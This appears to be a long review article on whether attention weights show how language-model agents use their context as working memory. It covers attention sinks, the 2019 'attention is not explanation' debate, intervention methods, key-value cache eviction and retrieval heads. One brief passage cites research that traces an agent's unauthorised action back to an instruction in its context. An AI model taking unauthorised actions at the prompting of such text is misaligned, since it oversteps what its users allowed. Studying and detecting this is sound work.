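# Do attention weights explain how language-model agents use working memory?

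## How an agent reads its own history

A language-model agent is a system that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as repairing a program or searching the web. It consists of the model, which takes in text and produces more text, and a surrounding program, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The harness assembles the text for the model, runs the tools the model requests and adds their results to the text before the next call. The model retains nothing between calls, so the text it receives must contain anything the agent needs to know about its own past.

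The model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Attention computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every earlier position, and software can display these weights as a heat map over the agent's history. A simple interpretation is that the bright passages make up the agent's working memory at that moment. If this were right, engineers could see at a glance why an agent broke an instruction or which web page misled it. Researchers have tested versions of this interpretation in several settings, often by changing something inside the model and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

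### A short run

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing date test without renaming any public function. The agent runs the tests, opens one file and decides on an edit. The harness calls the model three times, each time with a longer text.

| Call | In the context | Not in the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1: model asks to run the tests | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request | Test results, all files |
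| 2: model asks to open `dates.py` | The same, plus the first tool call and the error report | The contents of every file |
| 3: model decides on an edit | The same, plus the second tool call and the text of `dates.py` | Other files, including those that use the function |
| Much later, after a summary | Standing instructions, the summary, recent turns | The error report, and any part of the request that the summary omits |

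The context is all the text that the model can read at a given step. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, adding each token to the context before writing the next. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and attention operates within each call, as the model generates each token.

Every model has a maximum context length, called its context window. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's description of its coding agent, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. *KVMem* (2026) reports that repeated file reads, logs and edits can exhaust even a 200,000-token window. The harness then has to truncate, clear, mask or summarise older content, the options listed in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026). In the example, a summary such as "bug found in `dates.py`, edit made, tests still to run" would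 lose the ban on renaming. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, truncation also silently removes early constraints that still apply, because it discards text by age.

A model cannot attend to text that is no longer in its context. Some harnesses store old records elsewhere and paste back the ones that a search ranks highly, but attention weights do not record that search. So explaining why an agent forgot something may have to start with the harness.

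### From scores to an output

The transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the context. This vector, called the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little more than the current token. At the top, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token.

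Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of heads, which work in parallel. As *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) sets out the standard definitions, three learned matrices turn the residual-stream vector at each position into a query q, a key k and a value v. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information the current position needs, the key what kind an earlier position has to offer, and the value the content that will move. The head multiplies the current query with the key of each position i up to the current one, which yields a score:

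sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the division keeps the scores from growing with it. The softmax function then converts the scores into weights, all positive, that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The output of the head is the weighted sum of the values:

o = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Another matrix maps this output back to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position without access to the other positions.

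Later text cannot change what the model has computed at earlier positions, so the model can store the keys and values of all past tokens and reuse them, which saves a lot of computation. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token.

The item with the most attention weight doesn't always have the most effect on an agent's decision. In a hypothetical example, one attention head reads an error report, a ban on renaming and a greeting, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a full unit of weight on each item would add 0.1, 2 and 0 respectively to the model's preference for an edit that keeps the function's name, the actual contributions are about 0.07, 0.49 and 0. The error report would be by far the brightest item on a heat map of the weights, but the ban on renaming supplies almost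 nine tenths of the effect with a quarter of the weight.

*Expected Attention* (2025) presents a method for shrinking the key-value cache that ranks stored items by both their attention weight and the size of their value vector after the output matrix is applied. This ranking ignores the vector's direction, so a highly ranked item may push the decision the wrong way or in a direction that doesn't affect it. The paper also notes that fast implementations compute attention without ever holding the full table of weights in memory, so anyone who wants a heat map has to obtain the weights separately.

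An item also has many attention weights rather than one. Mistral-7B, a small open model, has 1,024 heads, and each gives its own weight to every pair of positions, so a heat map shows either a selection or an average. A head in layer 20 also draws on vectors to which 19 layers have already added information, some of it from positions further back. The ban on renaming may therefore reach the decision directly, through the full stop after it, or through the agent's own later restatement. Each weight describes only one step of such a route. If each layer can carry information any distance forward or leave it in place, there are 92,378 ways to move it forward ten positions in ten layers.

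### Where the weight goes

The weights of a head must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. In practice, the weight then goes to a few tokens, mostly at the very start of the text, whose values contribute almost nothing. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured where attention weight goes in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Attention sinks received 60 percent of the weight overall and 84 percent in one early layer. About half of the remainder went to the nearest 64 tokens, where heads gather local information such as the preceding word. Content words further back received 18 percent of the remainder, or about 7 percent of all attention, and distant function words, such as "the" and "of", received nearly as much. Hardly any head specialized in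 one operation. For the median head, the most frequent operation accounted for only 23 percent of its non-sink weight.

Oskin then took the weight a head had placed on sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the layers he tested, this hurt the model's predictions more than switching the head off. Weight on a sink is thus a way for the head to contribute nothing, and it would be a mistake to read it as a sign that the head is using the sink token's content.

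The census is a limited guide to agents because novels contain no tool results and Oskin's definition of a sink may include some genuine reading. It covers the first 64 positions and any token with more than 5 percent of a passage's total weight. But the standing instructions usually occupy the first positions in an agent's context, so a heat map would probably show high attention weights there whether or not the agent was following them.

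### Two senses of working memory

In their survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) draw on the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Nelson Cowan to define working memory as a limited-capacity mechanism, under active control, that selects, maintains and transforms the information a task needs at the moment. For example, someone adding 47 and 38 in their head holds the digits, carries the one and drops what is finished. Hu and colleagues argue that the plain context window is mainly a "passive, read-only buffer" by this standard, because the model can read its contents but has no explicit means to select, sustain or transform them. They reserve the term "working memory" for mechanisms that manage the context during a task, for instance by condensing a completed subtask into a short summary.

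In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition of working memory, temporary storage with active manipulation, but apply it more broadly. They write that an agent's working memory is most commonly the active context itself: the prompt, the reasoning so far, tool outputs and the key-value cache. They too expect more and more agents to learn to manage that context themselves.

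The disagreement is partly about where to draw the system's boundary. "Passive" describes the text well but the computation less well, because attention selects anew at every token and the feed-forward blocks transform what they receive. But no head can delete or rewrite what the cache already holds, so a stale instruction stays as readable as a current one until the harness removes it.

Working memory can mean the whole context or, more narrowly, the limited part of the available information that the model is holding ready and using now. Evidence that models have working memory in this narrower sense is mixed. In *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a number-guessing game to test whether models can hold a choice they have not written down. Across independent queries, the models failed to concentrate their probability on any single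 hidden number. *Verbalizable Representations*, by contrast, reports a small and changing set of internal vectors that stand for unspoken words, which the model can report on, keep active when instructed and reason with. When the researchers suppressed these vectors, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They found the vectors in the residual stream using a technique that translates them into words, without relying on attention weights.

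### Four claims

Writers who connect attention with memory or reflection make at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often of little use in judging the others.

The most modest claim, the route claim, is that earlier text reaches the current step through attention. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this claim when it interprets self-attention as a transient working memory in which queries retrieve content from stored keys and values. Shan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models*, likewise call attention the core technology behind the context window. For a standard transformer, the claim follows from the design, because no other component moves information between positions. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states as a formal result that the keys and values across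 all layers and heads form an exact internal state of the system, so computing the next token requires nothing else from the past.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can detect a concept injected into its earlier states. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, a fixed first exchange of a conversation. While the model computed the keys and values for that exchange, they added a vector for a concept such as "death" or "truth" in layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come through the cached keys and values. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might gain access to its earlier states, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to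 39.9 percent. Without the document, the probability rose from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Under the best of 24 prompts, the model's late layers carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Injection also changed the answers to some confusing factual questions, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may be a general disruption of the model. Still, the cache evidently carries information that is not in the text. The experiment does not show which positions received the attention weight.

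Attention is not the only route by which earlier text can influence a model's current processing in some newer designs. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys hybrid architectures that combine attention with a recurrent state, a compact running record that the model updates at each token. Earlier text can also influence the model through this state, and there are no attention weights for that part of the influence.

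The use claim, that the weights show which earlier items the model used, is much stronger. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces a model's output back to the texts responsible for it, gives this idea as the rationale for a baseline method, saying that attention weights reflect how much an input token influences the generation of an output token. The baseline averages the weights between a text and the answer to approximate that text's contribution. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026), which looks for the instruction behind an agent's unauthorised action, is more careful. It says that aggregated weights indicate which passages influence a decision, but uses them as features for a trained detector and declines to interpret individual weights as explanations. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) treats attention as a way to read and steer an agent's choice of tool, but finds that in real failures the model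 usually attends most to the correct tool and still picks another. Researchers have disputed the use claim since at least 2019, when the debate was about much simpler text classifiers.

The failure claim is that attention explains why models lose track of things. Gong and Zhang proposed this in 2024, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, as a hypothesis about the N-back task, a psychological test of keeping recent items in mind. The hypothesis should not be taken as their final view or the field's, because a later paper, *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), places the limit elsewhere, judging by its title. *SemaClaw* states as fact that an agent's reasoning gets worse as the model's attention spreads over an increasingly noisy history, even before the context window is full. That is plausible, but a noisy history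 could also do harm in other ways, such as by supplying bad examples to imitate.

The reflection claim is that attention implements self-reflection, a model's assessment of its own earlier output or state. Published claims tend to be narrower. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) comes closest. In a model trained for one number puzzle, it identifies 33 of 576 heads that place at least a tenth of their attention on the target number when the model has found the right answer, and shows that disabling heads of this kind can disable the model's checking. *ReflCtrl* (2025) suggests that a few heads in deep layers may directly control reflection. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) uses only attention maps. It reports that a reasoning model gave more weight to words such as "Wait" than its base model did, and infers that this likely contributes to excessive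 reflection. None of the three asserts that attention itself is self-reflection. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, discuss a different proposal, about systems that build a model of their own attention. Van Duijn and colleagues consider it "a matter for debate" whether the language model or the harness does the reflecting, since the harness often prompts the model to critique its answer.

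### What an intervention can establish

Attention weights may correlate with a behaviour, and even predict it well, without helping to produce it. Similarly, a speedometer's needle rises when the car goes faster, but bending the needle does not slow the car. To find a cause, researchers intervene by changing one thing and comparing what the model does with and without the change. The head in the worked example illustrates how much the choice of intervention matters.

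| Change | Weights on report, ban, greeting | Total added to the name-keeping edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Mask the error report | 0, 0.73, 0.27 | 1.46 |
| Mask the ban | 0.88, 0, 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Add 1 to the ban's score | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Ablate the head | none in use | 0 |

Masking tests whether a particular connection matters by setting an item's score to minus infinity, so that its weight becomes zero. The other weights then grow, so masking never removes just one item's influence. Here, masking the most attended item more than doubles the total. The item's content may also have reached another position before the masked layer. An attention bias is a gentler intervention that adds a number to the scores of chosen items before the softmax. If behaviour shifts steadily with the size of the bias, the weights on those items can steer it, at least in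 the range tested, but this doesn't show whether the model relied on them before the intervention.

Ablation switches off a whole component or replaces its output with an average. Almost any large ablation will damage a model, so the experiment needs a control. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a comparison of human and machine reasoning, ranks heads by their sensitivity to a problem's content or abstract form. It then sets increasing numbers of the top-ranked heads to zero and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. A lack of damage is also hard to interpret. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, reports that removing a head identified as critical for capitalisation changed the model's behaviour very little, because other parts compensated.

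Activation patching copies a component's output from one run into another. Suppose two runs of the coding agent differ only in whether the test passed. If copying one head's output from the failing run into the passing one makes the agent start an edit, that output carried enough information to change the decision. *Verbalizable Representations* uses a finer intervention that swaps the strengths of two concepts within a vector and leaves the rest unchanged. Patching is good at locating information that affects the agent's decisions, but each result has been shown only for the pairs of runs the researchers chose.

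A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from the model's internal vectors without intervening on them. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) finds that the internal states of a model that rarely writes reflective text still clearly distinguish reflective from non-reflective contexts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a related gap by applying the model's own output matrix to intermediate layers. Near layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 percent, but the last two or three layers then suppressed it. The readout, the step from internal information to the answer, mostly failed to pass the information on.

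Ablating a head can show that the head matters, but not whether its pattern of attention weights does, because ablation removes the head's values along with its weights. Testing the weights alone requires keeping the values and changing only the weights, by masking, adding a bias or substituting a different pattern. Oskin's sink experiment did this by redistributing a head's weight over recent tokens, and the result differed from that of zeroing the same head.

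## Changing attention without changing the output

Researchers first changed only the attention weights in text classifiers, models that assign a label to a passage. Authors often presented attention heat maps as explanations of these models' decisions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the weights explain a decision, words with high weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

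### The dispute over text classifiers

Jain and Wallace worked mainly with bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text forwards and backwards and produce a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer weights the hidden states, and a final layer turns their weighted sum into a prediction. Each text therefore has one set of attention weights, whereas a language model has thousands. The datasets included film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and question-answering tasks.

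Jain and Wallace measured how strongly the prediction responded to a small change in each input word (the gradient) and how much it changed when they deleted the word. They ranked the words by each measure and compared these rankings with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the average τ between weights and gradients was 0.37, which means they put roughly two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. On posts about hockey and baseball, the average was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, τ was at least 0.65 on every classification dataset. They suspected that the LSTM caused the low agreement, because each of its hidden states can carry information from the whole text. A high weight on the hidden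 state for "waste" may therefore reflect other words too. The same caution applies to the upper layers of a transformer.

Next, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. For one negative review, the model's output was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive, and the heat map highlighted "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and left the output at 0.01. Such weights existed for many texts in most datasets. The clearest exception was discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words almost determine the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

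Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the adversarial test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights freely for each text, whereas a model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. A trained model might never produce the weights they chose. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

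They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. Setting all attention weights equal during training lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They dropped both datasets, since shuffling weights that a model hardly needs is a poor test of attention. On the diabetes dataset, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

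Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained adversarial models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, though less dramatically than the search for each text. On IMDb, one such model matched the original's F1 score, while its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. To test whether these weights were as informative as the originals, they gave them to a simple model that looks at each word without its neighbours. The table shows that model's F1 scores.

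| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful, or scored within 0.001 of the most useful, on all four tasks. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task. But both papers found that a model can make the same predictions with quite different weights, so a heat map of the weights isn't the only possible account of a decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its output. Their results are consistent with attention being a plausible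 explanation, but give reason to doubt that it is a faithful one.

The exchange couldn't settle the question for models that generate text. Jain and Wallace left sequence generation for future work. In their classifiers, a change in attention affected only one weighted sum and the label chosen from it. In a language model, a change in an early layer alters the vectors from which every later layer computes its queries, keys and values. Those layers could amplify the change or dampen it.

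### A bias toward function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied this question in small text-generating models. Average attention falls steeply with distance. In GPT-2, a token 80 positions back receives 92 percent less attention than one five positions back. Dangal and Shakya asked whether this drop limits what a model can retrieve. They suspected that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) relay information forward, so increasing attention to them should help retrieval.

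Their intervention, Relay-Aware Attention, is an attention bias, Bᵢ, toward function tokens:

aᵢ′ = softmaxᵢ(q · kᵢ / √d + Bᵢ)

Bᵢ equals a constant δ if token i is a function token and 0 otherwise. They tried values of δ up to 2, using the same value in every head of every layer. They report that at δ = 2, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

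The effects were small or inconsistent. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer distances, so the net effect was near zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by as much as 5 points. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that it summarises a computation without driving it.

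This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The models have between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters, and each LLaMA result rests on two random seeds, so the harm to LLaMA-3B may not replicate. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although the null results at 40 to 90 tokens matter most to their argument. The average rise, 16 to 24 percent, is also puzzlingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight relative to unbiased tokens by 7.4, so function tokens that started with 10 percent of a head's attention would end with 45 percent. Function tokens may already have had most of the weight, or the average may include other tokens. OPT's starting value, 0.0113, suggests that it does, because it is the same as OPT's average for all tokens at that distance.

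A more basic problem is that it's unclear what the percentage points measure. The paper reports the effects as changes in "degradation", and the only formula it gives for degradation is the fall in attention weight with distance. If the results use that formula, they compare one attention statistic with another and don't directly test the model's predictions.

A separate experiment did measure behaviour. Each trial contained four similar facts about invented names, separated by filler text, and ended with a cue for one of them. The model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen by chance about 25 percent of the time.

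| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Success at 10 tokens | Success at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that the rate at which attention falls does not predict retrieval, and they treat the gap between OPT and LLaMA-1B as their best evidence. But attention falls more slowly in OPT, and OPT retrieves better, as one would expect if the rate mattered. All three models rank in the same order on both measures, but they also differ in size and training, so this order doesn't show that the rate matters either. Results within the two larger models support the conclusion better. Both models retrieved facts more often when the facts were more distant, even though average attention to distant tokens was lower. However, the facts were also further apart at longer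 distances, which may have made them easier to keep separate.

### Why the output can stay the same

Suppose a head's weights change from aᵢ to aᵢ′ while its value vectors stay fixed. Its output then changes by

o′ − o = Σᵢ (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) vᵢ

The original and altered attention weights each add up to 1, so the changes in weight add up to zero. If all the value vectors were identical, no change in attention could affect the output. In general, moving weight between two positions changes the output only if their value vectors differ in a way that the rest of the model responds to. Moving weight between tokens with very small value vectors, such as attention sinks, has little effect.

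Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found that this explains much of the 2019 result. In those classifiers, the final score is the weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would produce on its own. On news articles, a single hidden state gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.89, so almost any weighting would have given the same answer. When they trained the model to keep each hidden state close to the vector of its own word, this average fell to 0.62. Shuffling the weights then lowered F1 by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.9 without this training. With normal attention, the training lowered F1 by less than one point. The same attention mechanism can therefore matter very little or a lot, depending on what the hidden states contain.

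Averaging over heads can hide effects too. Some heads may use commas to find clause boundaries, while others do unrelated work that extra attention to commas would disrupt. Adding the same bias to every head could help some heads while harming others, so the null results of Relay-Aware Attention don't rule out large effects in particular heads. Outputs can also differ when average attention is nearly the same. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. Averaged over heads, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1 percent of attention when the model broke the instruction and 1.2 percent when it followed it, and "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both cases.

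Finally, other components can compensate for the change. The 2019 classifiers had no later layers that could do this, but language models have many. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with that layer's output from other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's original answer, and some late feed-forward layers that had been lowering that answer's score lowered it less. The compensation was partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) likewise found imperfect compensation for many individual heads in later layers.

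A well-studied case involves sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest.

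Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In four models that judged statements true or false, they identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the answer, then varied the signal from these neurons in steps from its normal value to its opposite. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then jump, but 68 of the 81 later components they tested changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. On this account, most of the apparent compensation comes from components that already opposed the signal and oppose it less as it weakens. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 name task behaved the same way.

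On either account, compensation makes null results such as Dangal and Shakya's weaker evidence, even where the change in attention is real.

### Cache eviction as a practical test

Several methods save memory by ranking tokens by attention and discarding the low-ranked ones from the key-value cache. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, while SnapKV counts only attention from the most recent queries. Both also keep recent tokens. If attention weights identify the tokens a model needs, these methods should discard the rest with little loss in performance.

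In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) found that attention scores worked well for choosing which tokens to keep in the cache. They compared several methods, including a version of SnapKV they had adapted to long answers, on eight reasoning benchmarks. A distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters solved 70 percent of grade-school maths problems with the full cache. With room for only 128 tokens, it solved 72 percent using SnapKV, 37 percent using H2O, and 6 percent when it kept just the first few and the most recent tokens. With room for 512 tokens, the figures were 72, 61 and 56 percent.

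In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are responsible for the good performance. Their method keeps the whole prompt and discards older tokens outside it at random, separately in each head. Across the main results for three models, it was significantly better than an established method in 31 of 60 comparisons and significantly worse in one. They also ran several methods with and without a rule that protects the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the cache held about a quarter of a typical reasoning trace.

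| What the method keeps | Qwen3-4B, maths: no rule | With prompt | Phi-4-reasoning, science: no rule | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest recent attention (SnapKV) | 70.3 | 82.9 | 44.2 | 66.7 |
| High attention, few duplicates (R-KV) | 81.0 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| Most recent tokens | 24.6 | 84.3 | 32.3 | 65.8 |
| Random tokens | 45.9 | 87.4 | 43.4 | 67.8 |

The full cache scored 93.9 and 70.7 percent. Most of the differences between methods came from whether the question stayed in the cache. When it did, ranking the remaining tokens by attention was no better than choosing them at random. Wang and colleagues think the same factor explains the large gaps in earlier evaluations, including that of Liu and colleagues. It doesn't explain why SnapKV nearly matched the full cache in Liu and colleagues' study but fell far short of it in Wang and colleagues' study, which used different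 models, tasks and cache sizes.

Random eviction can succeed even if the highly attended tokens were useful. Reasoning models often restate intermediate results, and each head has its own copy of every token, so deleting one copy may do little harm. Wang and colleagues planted a fact in a reasoning trace and controlled which of the eight groups of cached keys and values in each layer retained it. The model recovered the fact in 3 percent of trials with the best single group, 1 percent with the next best, 60 percent with those two together, and 99 percent with all eight. Eviction is also a harder test of attention weights than a heat map, because the weights must predict what the model will need later. They could be accurate about the current step and still fail this test.

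Random eviction fails when information appears only once. In trials where a passcode appeared long before the question about it, random eviction never preserved the passcode, SnapKV preserved it 0.4 percent of the time, and R-KV, which favours tokens unlike the rest of the cache, preserved it 84 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues consider such facts rare in reasoning traces, but these facts may be more common in agent runs, where a file name or an error code can appear in a single tool result and matter many steps later. A token that recent steps haven't used gets little recent attention, so a method like SnapKV may discard it just before it becomes important.

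## Looking up a fact stated earlier

The best evidence that attention works as a form of memory comes from tasks in which a model must repeat something from much earlier in its context, such as a passcode or a file name. A small set of attention heads locates the relevant passage and copies from it, and the model fails the task when researchers switch these heads off.

### Retrieval heads

The idea comes from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and then asks about it. One needle was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The researchers checked that the models could not answer from their training alone, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

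Their retrieval score measures how often a head appears to copy. Whenever the model writes a token from the needle, they look up which earlier token has the head's highest attention weight. The head gets credit if that token is in the needle and is the same as the one the model is writing. The score is the share of the needle's tokens for which the head gets credit. Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", and each word is one token:

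| Model writes | Head A attends most to | Credit | Head B attends most to | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | eat | yes | Park | no |
| a | start of the text | no | eat | no |
| sandwich | sandwich | yes | a | no |
| in | sandwich | no | sandwich | no |
| Dolores | Dolores | yes | in | no |
| Park | Park | yes | Dolores | no |

Head A scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Head B scores 0, although its highest weight is always inside the needle and it may well help the model keep its place. The size of the weight doesn't matter either, so a head that gives 0.40 to the right token and 0.45 to an attention sink gets no credit.

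Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They counted a head as a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1. In models from four families, only 3 to 6 percent of heads met this threshold, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Models derived from the same base model, for example by training it to chat, had nearly the same retrieval heads.

A high score is only correlational evidence, because a head can attend to the token the model is writing without contributing to it. The researchers therefore masked the heads with the highest scores. With 50 heads masked, about 5 percent of the total, every model scored below 50 percent on the needle test, while masking random heads did much less damage. The answers first lost details, such as the name of the park, and then became fluent inventions, such as going to the beach. Like any ablation,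 this shows that the heads matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their attention patterns.

The pattern was still informative about failures in the unmasked models. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, a typical attention sink. When it answered with an irrelevant part of the text, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage.

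Wu and colleagues also masked retrieval heads in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it on general knowledge, multi-step questions and grade-school maths. Masking had little effect when the model gave only an answer, but when it wrote out its reasoning first, it became much less accurate and overlooked information stated in the question. Wu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning depends on these heads because each step refers back to the question and to earlier steps.

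### Different heads for different tasks and tokens

Copying word for word is a narrow kind of retrieval. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead scored heads by how much attention they give from the words of a question to the documents that answer it. It used 70 examples from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term memory in chat assistants. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 for copying. Masking the 32 query-focused heads almost eliminated success on the needle test, while masking the 32 copying heads reduced it much less. The copying score had therefore missed heads that matter for the needle test, even though it was based on that test.

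Zhang and colleagues also used the attention weights of 16 of these heads to rank passages by relevance to a question. To remove attention that a passage would receive whatever the question, they subtracted its score for the empty query "N/A". On LongMemEval, the ten highest-ranked passages then included 91.8 percent of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3 percent for a similar method that uses all heads and 77.6 percent for a dedicated search model. The choice of heads made less difference to the final answers, which were correct 60.2 percent of the time with the selected heads and 58.1 percent with all heads. Attention may be a better guide here than in cache eviction because this method reads the weights after the question has arrived, whereas eviction methods have to predict what the model will need later.

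The best heads also change when the answer is in a different language from the source. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) hid a needle in one language and asked for the answer in another. They credited a head when it attended most to the counterpart of the word the model was writing. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 heads for answers in German were among the top 15 for copying German text. Masking 25 of these cross-language heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by an average of 37.3 points on reasoning tasks with question and answer in the same language, compared with 19.5 for copying heads. Some of the extra damage may have little to do with retrieval, since masking the cross-language heads also made the models worse at keeping to one language. On one of the Chinese benchmarks, however, masking the copying heads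 did more harm.

Even within a single answer, the heads that copy change from token to token. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying test separately at each step. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads passed at each step, but 238 passed at least once. On average, only 28 percent of the heads that copied in at least one of two consecutive steps copied in both.

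To test whether this matters, Lin and colleagues ran the model once for each token, noted which heads were copying, switched those heads off and ran the step again. This did far more damage than switching off the same average number of heads from a fixed list. The comparison favours the changing set, because they chose it knowing which token the model was about to write, whereas they chose the fixed list in advance.

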